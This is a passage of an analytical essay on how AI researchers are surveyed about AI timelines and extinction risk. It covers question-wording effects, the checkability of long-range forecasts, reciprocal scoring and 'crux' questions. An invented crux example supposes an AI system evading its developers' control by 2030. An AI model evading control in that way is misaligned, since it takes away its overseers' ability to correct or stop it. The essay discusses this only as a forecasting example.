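Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organisers give them equal weight. The 2023 survey's published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups whose forecasts were 17 years apart.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap is much larger between two questions about machines outperforming people at everything. The first is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, termed "high-level machine intelligence" in the survey. The second is when all occupations will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached 50%. The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio.

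| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap in years between the two dates has narrowed since 2022 only because both dates have moved closer to the present. The expected wait for AI to be able to do every occupation was 2.7 times as long as the wait for it to be able to do every task in 2016, and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

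The dates are also in the wrong order, because full automation of occupations should come before full automation of tasks, or at the same time. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. They might be able to do every occupation sooner, since some tasks may belong to no occupation.

The objection that a job is more than its separate tasks works only if respondents understood "task" narrowly. Machines could then perhaps do each thing a surgeon does without being able to run an operation, because deciding what to do next during the operation would not count as a task.

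The organisers call the gap surprising and say they don't know its cause. They suggest several ways in which respondents may have understood the questions differently:

- **Disruption.** Only the question on tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption.
- **Adoption.** People may have estimated when businesses would actually replace their workers, although the 2023 wording told them to consider feasibility and not adoption.
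- **Physical work.** People may have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.
- **Earlier questions.** Before the question on all occupations, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job that they expected to be among the last to go.

Disruption could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought it had a substantial chance of happening. Suppose respondents in 2023 thought there was an 80% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2116 if science continued undisturbed. To lower that to 50%, they would have to expect disruption to prevent it in 37.5% of the cases where it would otherwise have happened.

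The 2016 answers on single jobs suggest that neither adoption nor physical work is the main cause of the difference. The median forecasts for surgeons were 31 to 46 years, depending on where respondents had studied, although surgery needs great dexterity and hospitals would probably be slow to hand it over to machines. For AI researchers, who work mostly at computers, the forecasts were 80 to 124 years. The combined forecast for every task, which should include everything an AI researcher does, was 45 years. The question is still easy to misread as one about adoption. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report on the forecasting field, describes the occupations forecast as requiring economic deployment.

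The earlier questions therefore look like the best explanation. Respondents know in detail what makes their own job hard, and a question that reminds them of those difficulties may lead them to give a much later date. In 2023, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as among the last to be automated. If this explanation is right, the gap is not just a misunderstanding, because people who add decades to a forecast after thinking about one familiar job had not considered that job when they answered about "every task".

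Alexander also concludes that many respondents made up their answers on the spot. He compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". The choice of word could sway people without a clear opinion, but not those with firm convictions.

Researchers could test this explanation with the anonymised answers AI Impacts has published. If the gap comes from people without settled views, it should be smaller among those who say they had thought a lot about the subject, whereas an ambiguous question should produce about the same gap however much respondents had thought about it.

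### Could "5%" mean one in a million?

When a survey asks for the probability of extinction as a percentage, a respondent who considers it almost impossible may think only of whole numbers from 0 to 100 and write 5%.

An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the wording of a question could have a very large effect on the answers. They asked members of the public, all college graduates, for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the usual percentage format, the median was 5%. When they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 30 million. Accounts of the experiment differ on whether these figures cover all causes of extinction or only AI, but in all of them the format changed the median by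 a factor of roughly a million.

The experiment changed two things at once, so it can't show whether the examples or the odds made the difference. The lightning figure may have suggested that the right answer was very small, just as a percentage box may suggest an answer of at least 1%. A better design would have four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples. The examples would include common events as well as rare ones.

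A low probability isn't necessarily more accurate because it was given as odds. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million puts the chance of humanity ending at a hundredth of the quoted chance of being killed by lightning. Few people can have a reason to choose that number over 1 in 300,000 or 1 in 3 billion.

AI Impacts doubts that its own results are undermined by the experiment. It argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. This assumes that people start with a tiny number and round it. Someone with only a sense that something is unlikely might well choose 5%, and the college graduates' median in the percentage format was at least 5%.

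AI Impacts also points out that many respondents gave larger answers, and that if 5% really means less than 1%, it is hard to say what 10% or 50% means. This argument has become stronger since 2023, because in the 2024 survey just over half of respondents gave at least 10%, and Portfolio reports that 26% gave at least 25%. The median would have been the same even if every answer below 10% had meant practically zero.

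The organisers add that the effect has appeared only once. They accept that AI researchers might show a similar effect to some extent, although quantitative training may protect them. Asking a random group of the Expert Survey's respondents for odds could test this.

### Do the questions suggest catastrophe?

Some critics object to the content of the questions as well as their format. Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the 2023 survey, told Scientific American that several questions make respondents assume that machines able to do every task will exist. He thinks almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey's question about extinction doesn't specify how it would happen, what the AI could do or when.

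O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future, hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of what the risks are. They instead asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. The finding that only 3% chiefly feared existential risk comes from those answers.

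That 3% looks less striking beside the other categories. Malicious use, the most common, accounted for only 10.6% of answers, and alignment and control accounted for 4%. The open question does not prompt people to think of catastrophe, but it requires them to choose one worry, so their answers cannot show how likely they think the others are.

Katja Grace, who leads the Expert Survey, replies that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a real concern. AI Impacts adds that half of the 2023 respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any about extinction. Its main defence is that median answers to four versions of the extinction question were 5% or 10%.

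| Version in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines can do every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The medians are close, but the answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction through AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher median and mean, as they had in 2022. In 2023 the difference between the means was large enough that chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time. Naming a cause apparently makes a catastrophe easier to imagine. This supports the complaint that wording can raise the estimates, but also suggests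 that specifying a mechanism, as van Erven wanted, might raise them further.

The question about long-run outcomes is the best test of Dietterich's complaint because respondents must assume that the machines exist. They also divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad" covers more than extinction or disempowerment, so its probability should normally be at least as high. Yet its mean probability was little more than half the mean for the general extinction question. Assuming that the machines exist evidently did not inflate the answers, but asking about catastrophe alone may well have.

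The similar medians show that the typical answer does not depend on one particular phrase. But all four versions mention extinction and ask for percentages, so the medians don't show whether answers would change without those features. Most respondents also answered two of the four versions, so some may have repeated a number they had already given.

### Which results survive rewording

The Expert Survey's dates for human-level AI fall in the 2040s or the next century, depending on the question. The direction of change depends much less on the wording. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations, and both moved earlier again in 2024. Even the respondents in the fixed-years format, who gave the later dates in 2023, expected machines that can do every task in 34 years, compared with 37 years for the combined sample in 2022.

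Some differences between groups of respondents also persist when the question is worded differently. In 2016, people who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task 44 years sooner than people who had studied in North America did, and every occupation 64 years sooner, although neither group gave consistent dates across the two questions.

Answers about present policy seem less sensitive to wording than forecasts. In 2023 the organisers asked whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority, and for one group they added work on bias in AI models to the list of examples. The extra example made no detectable difference to the answers, and 70% of respondents wanted the research to have a higher priority. This was a smaller change in wording than replacing tasks with occupations, so it is a weaker test.

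In each of the four versions of the extinction question, at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or more. This is good evidence that many AI researchers don't dismiss the risk when asked for a percentage. It doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since the mean varied from 9% to 19% with the wording. The answers also aren't estimates for extinction alone, because every version covered other outcomes too, and some respondents wrote that they had those in mind.

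## What can support an estimate that cannot yet be checked?

A researcher could give the same chance of extinction however the question is worded and still be badly wrong, and the outcome may not be known for decades. Other claims in AI surveys may never have a clear outcome. For example, the claim that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining has no date and no agreed test.

A forecast with a fixed date can still be too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* discusses forecasts from the 1970s and 1980 about the year 2000. One predicted a world population of 6.35 billion, which is easy to compare with the actual figure of about 6.1 billion. Another predicted that a satellite system would relay data "at gigabit rates", without saying whether a single brief transmission would count. People in 2100 could likewise disagree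 about whether humanity had suffered "permanent and severe disempowerment". Open Philanthropy adds that the data needed to score a forecast may be secret or untrustworthy, or may no longer be collected.

Forecasts of extinction are even harder to check, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and another gives it 1%. In every future where somebody is alive to calculate their Brier scores, the first person gets 0.04 and the second gets 0.0001, so the second scores better whatever the true risk was. Survival would be slight evidence for the second person's forecast, because it gave survival a 99% chance and the first person's gave it 80%.

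### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Readers could have more faith in estimates that cannot yet be checked if people who forecast well over a few years also did so over decades. Researchers have rarely been able to test this, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) did in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years.

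Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and secessions. To count as an expert on nuclear proliferation in 1997, a person had to give at least 4 out of 5 to the statement that much of her career had involved the subject. The instructions allowed a rating that high only for people who had written about the subject, which made this self-rating more concrete than most.

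The table compares their Brier scores with the score from always giving the base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Share that happened | Base rate only | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
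| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Everyone's scores got worse with time, but partly because more of the events had happened by then, which made the questions harder. Comparing the scores with the base rate allows for this. The proliferation experts' error was a third of the base-rate forecaster's at 10 years and half at 25. On borders, the experts' error was about two-thirds of the base-rate forecaster's at 10 years and nearly nine-tenths at 25. Skill therefore declined between 10 and 25 years on both subjects, and on borders little was left. (The 5-year scores for nuclear weapons say little about skill, since only one of the 42 forecast events happened that soon.)

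Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. The proliferation experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years, compared with the non-experts' 52%, and they gave lower probabilities to the changes that did not happen. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the requirements for building a bomb are much better understood than the causes of border changes. Forecasts of AI capabilities can draw on measured trends, but there are no past cases of human extinction from which to learn its causes.

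The study was a favourable test for long-range forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues chose to ask about things that change slowly, over a period they describe as placid. Only three countries changed their nuclear status, and two of them, India and Pakistan, did so in the same year, so the proliferation result depends on few independent events. The answer scale rose in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of answers were zero. Steps that large could not separate a 1% risk from a 4% risk, and people in AI surveys often disagree about differences of that size.

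The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, which is closer to the kind of catastrophe covered in AI surveys.

| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No such attack took place in the first 25 years, so the experts have the better scores so far. If one had happened in the first ten years, their average score over the two periods would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the other group. Their good record therefore depends on a single outcome, and it doesn't help anyone choose between the groups' longer forecasts, which are almost the same.

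### Consistency over time

An organiser can at least check whether someone's long-range estimates agree with her short-range ones. If a risk is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that the event happens at least once in T periods is:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year compounds to 63% over a century. People can get this wrong by repeating the yearly figure, which gives 1%, or by adding up the yearly risks, which gives 100%.

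Tetlock and colleagues used a formula to calculate what each person's 5-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years. People's actual 10- and 25-year forecasts differed from the implied ones by 8 percentage points on average. Most people whose 5-year forecast was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than the formula implied. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula, which the researchers take as a sign that coherent forecasters are more accurate. But in their regression, expertise made no significant difference to how closely people followed the formula. The formula also assumes a constant risk, whereas someone may reasonably expect the danger from AI to be concentrated in a few decades.

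Some inconsistencies don't depend on any such assumption. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports a survey of former participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, although a later deadline can't lower the chance. The difference is small, but it shows that a strong forecasting record doesn't guarantee settled views on the distant future.

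### Near-term accuracy and views on long-term risk

The tournament partly tested whether near-term accuracy could help identify whose views on extinction to trust. Once 38 of its questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

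If all 169 participants entered the comparison, chance alone could easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. The result makes a strong relationship unlikely but can't rule out a weak one. Noise in the accuracy scores could also make the relationship look weaker than it is. If accuracy on 38 questions correlates at 0.7 with lasting skill, an observed correlation of 0.15 would correspond to a true one of about 0.21.

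Surveying more people would not fix the narrow choice of questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. The specialists had also done better on the four AI outcomes and worse on climate technology. A test of only AI questions might therefore have favoured people with high estimates of AI risk. But those four outcomes may all reflect the same fast trend, so the test's result would be weak evidence about extinction.

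A correlation of zero doesn't prove that forecasting skill fails to carry over, either. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3%. The best forecasters all say 3%, while half of the worst say 1% and the other half say 5%. Accuracy has carried over perfectly, but the average estimate is 3% in both groups, so the correlation is zero. To detect this, the institute would have to check whether the more accurate people agreed more closely with one another, and even then their agreement could come from a shared mistake.

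Forecasts of general AI, meaning systems that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people, also have few outcomes to be checked against. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by RAND in April 2026, lists the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses. Large language models drafted most of the review, and researchers directed and checked their work. It advises governments to use the forecasts to plan for a range of possible futures rather than rely on one date.

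The review finds some support in the fact that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. It argues that this agreement is stronger evidence because the methods are independent, but they are not fully independent. According to Hadshar, when teams in the tournament listed their reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, some mentioned that other forecasts had recently moved earlier, and some cited a well-known model based on computing power.

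### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Organisers cannot yet reward forecasters for being right about 2100, so they have looked for something else to reward. Hadshar notes that the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for its long-range questions. In its basic form, a forecaster predicts the median answer of a second group of capable people considering the same question, and earns more the closer she gets.

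The method encourages honesty if the forecaster expects the second group to see the same evidence and judge it well. Her best guess at the group's answer is then also her best guess at the truth, so she has a reason to work hard on the question and no reason to exaggerate to make a point.

If she thinks the others are wrong, however, she does best by hiding her belief, even if she has evidence that they have missed. Suppose she believes that a risk is 30% but expects the second group's median to be 5%, and the penalty is the squared distance from that median. She would then expect a penalty of (0.30 − 0.05)², or 0.0625, for answering 30% and none for answering 5%. If two groups predict each other's answers, any number that both expect can become the stable answer, whether it is 1% or 20%.

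Organisers can avoid losing the dissenting view by asking respondents for both their own forecasts and predictions of their peers' answers. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked their 67 participants for both on when the first digital minds would arrive and what the public would believe about them. The researchers then examined whether participants who predicted their peers well gave different forecasts about digital minds.

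Researchers can measure immediately how accurately participants predict their peers' answers, but this accuracy is mainly evidence of knowing the community. The participants' median probability that digital minds would exist by 2050 was 50%. Someone who predicted that median would get a perfect score even if no computer ever had an experience. The sample probably leans towards people who take digital minds seriously, so a philosopher who knew the arguments but expected her peers to be more sceptical would score badly. Someone who regularly attends the field's workshops might score well by remembering what people there usually say.

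### Asking what a panel will say later

Another substitute is a later judgement by people the organisers trust. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid AI progress, and asked its members what percentage of the panel would choose each one in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

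The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. Readers objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning. The institute changed its wording and made clear that panellists would be choosing the closest scenario, which might win votes even if many of its details had not come true.

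A vote share can differ greatly from a probability. Suppose a panellist thinks that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 10% would choose it if it were not.

| Her probability of rapid progress | Average vote share she expects | Most likely vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 10% |
| 40% | 38% | 10% |
| 60% | 52% | 80% |

If a panel member reports the average share, someone who knew her assumptions could work out her probability from it. If she reports the most likely share, her answer is 10% whether she gives rapid progress a 10% or a 40% chance. We can't tell which number each member reported, so we can't convert the panel's answers into probabilities. A separate question asking how likely each scenario is to be the closest match would solve this.

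The panellists are predicting which scenario the panel will choose in 2030, so they have to predict each other's judgement as well as the rate of progress. A panellist who expects rapid progress but thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit it must lower her answer. When they choose, the panellists will also have a motive to pick the scenario that makes their own earlier views look right.

One tournament question had a single judge, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and asked when he would affirm that general AI exists. The median superforecaster gave this a 21% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI would be able to cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. These answers can both be right, because Bostrom might accept a weaker system as general AI, but they show how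 much a forecast can depend on the judge's standard.

### Earlier questions on which the two sides disagree

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments that would hold people strictly accountable for short-term accuracy. For that to help with long-term risks, organisers need near-term questions that bear on the long-term disagreement. Karger and colleagues report that the two sides of that disagreement exchanged arguments for four months in the 2022 tournament, with rewards for good ones, but neither materially changed the other's views.

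The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and that they expected to change their estimates the most.

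To find a crux, each person estimates how likely an event is and how high she would consider the long-term risk if it did or did not happen. Her current estimate of the risk must equal the average of those two risk estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome. In this invented example, the event is that an AI system evades its developers' control in a specified way by 2030.

| | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
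|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event by 2030 | 50% | 10% |
| Catastrophe risk if it happens | 30% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.07% |
| Catastrophe risk now | 20% | 0.12% |

If the event happened, the sceptics' estimate would be five times as high, but the gap between the two groups would grow from about 20 to 29 percentage points because both would become more worried. The answer to a question can therefore matter to both groups without bringing their estimates much closer together.

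An outside observer could still learn from the outcome, because the concerned group considers the event five times as likely as the sceptics do. If it happens, an observer who had trusted the two groups' views of near-term AI equally should favour the concerned group's by five to one. How much this bears on extinction depends on whether the groups disagree about extinction because of those near-term views. A sceptic may expect AI to advance very quickly but still think people will keep control of it, and a question about benchmark scores won't test that belief.

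This approach rewards conformity less than predicting other people's answers does, because events determine who was right. But participants who choose questions together may favour ones that both sides find comfortable, or promise to change their minds more than they will. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose that each side publish in advance how much particular results would change its view. Independent reviewers would then mark down anyone who broke that commitment without a testable reason.

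### AI systems as forecasters

By mid-2026, AI systems had become serious competitors to human forecasters on ordinary questions. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement that AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its standard set of questions. This means only that the test did not detect a difference. On 20 August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament, including first. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds such systems, says these are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head contests.

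Much less is known about the questions that matter most here. The search for cruxes depends on conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them around mid-2025. Newer systems may have improved, and the institute is preparing another test. AI systems also seem to share human forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

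There is no comparable evidence on how AI systems perform over decades. In principle, researchers could get some without waiting by training a system only on text written before 1998, asking it the questions that Tetlock's forecasters answered in 1997, and scoring it on 25 years of events. With many such systems, they could check whether the ones that were best over one year were also best over 25. They would have to ensure that the training text contained no later knowledge, and a positive result would apply to human experts only if their skill carries over in the same way.
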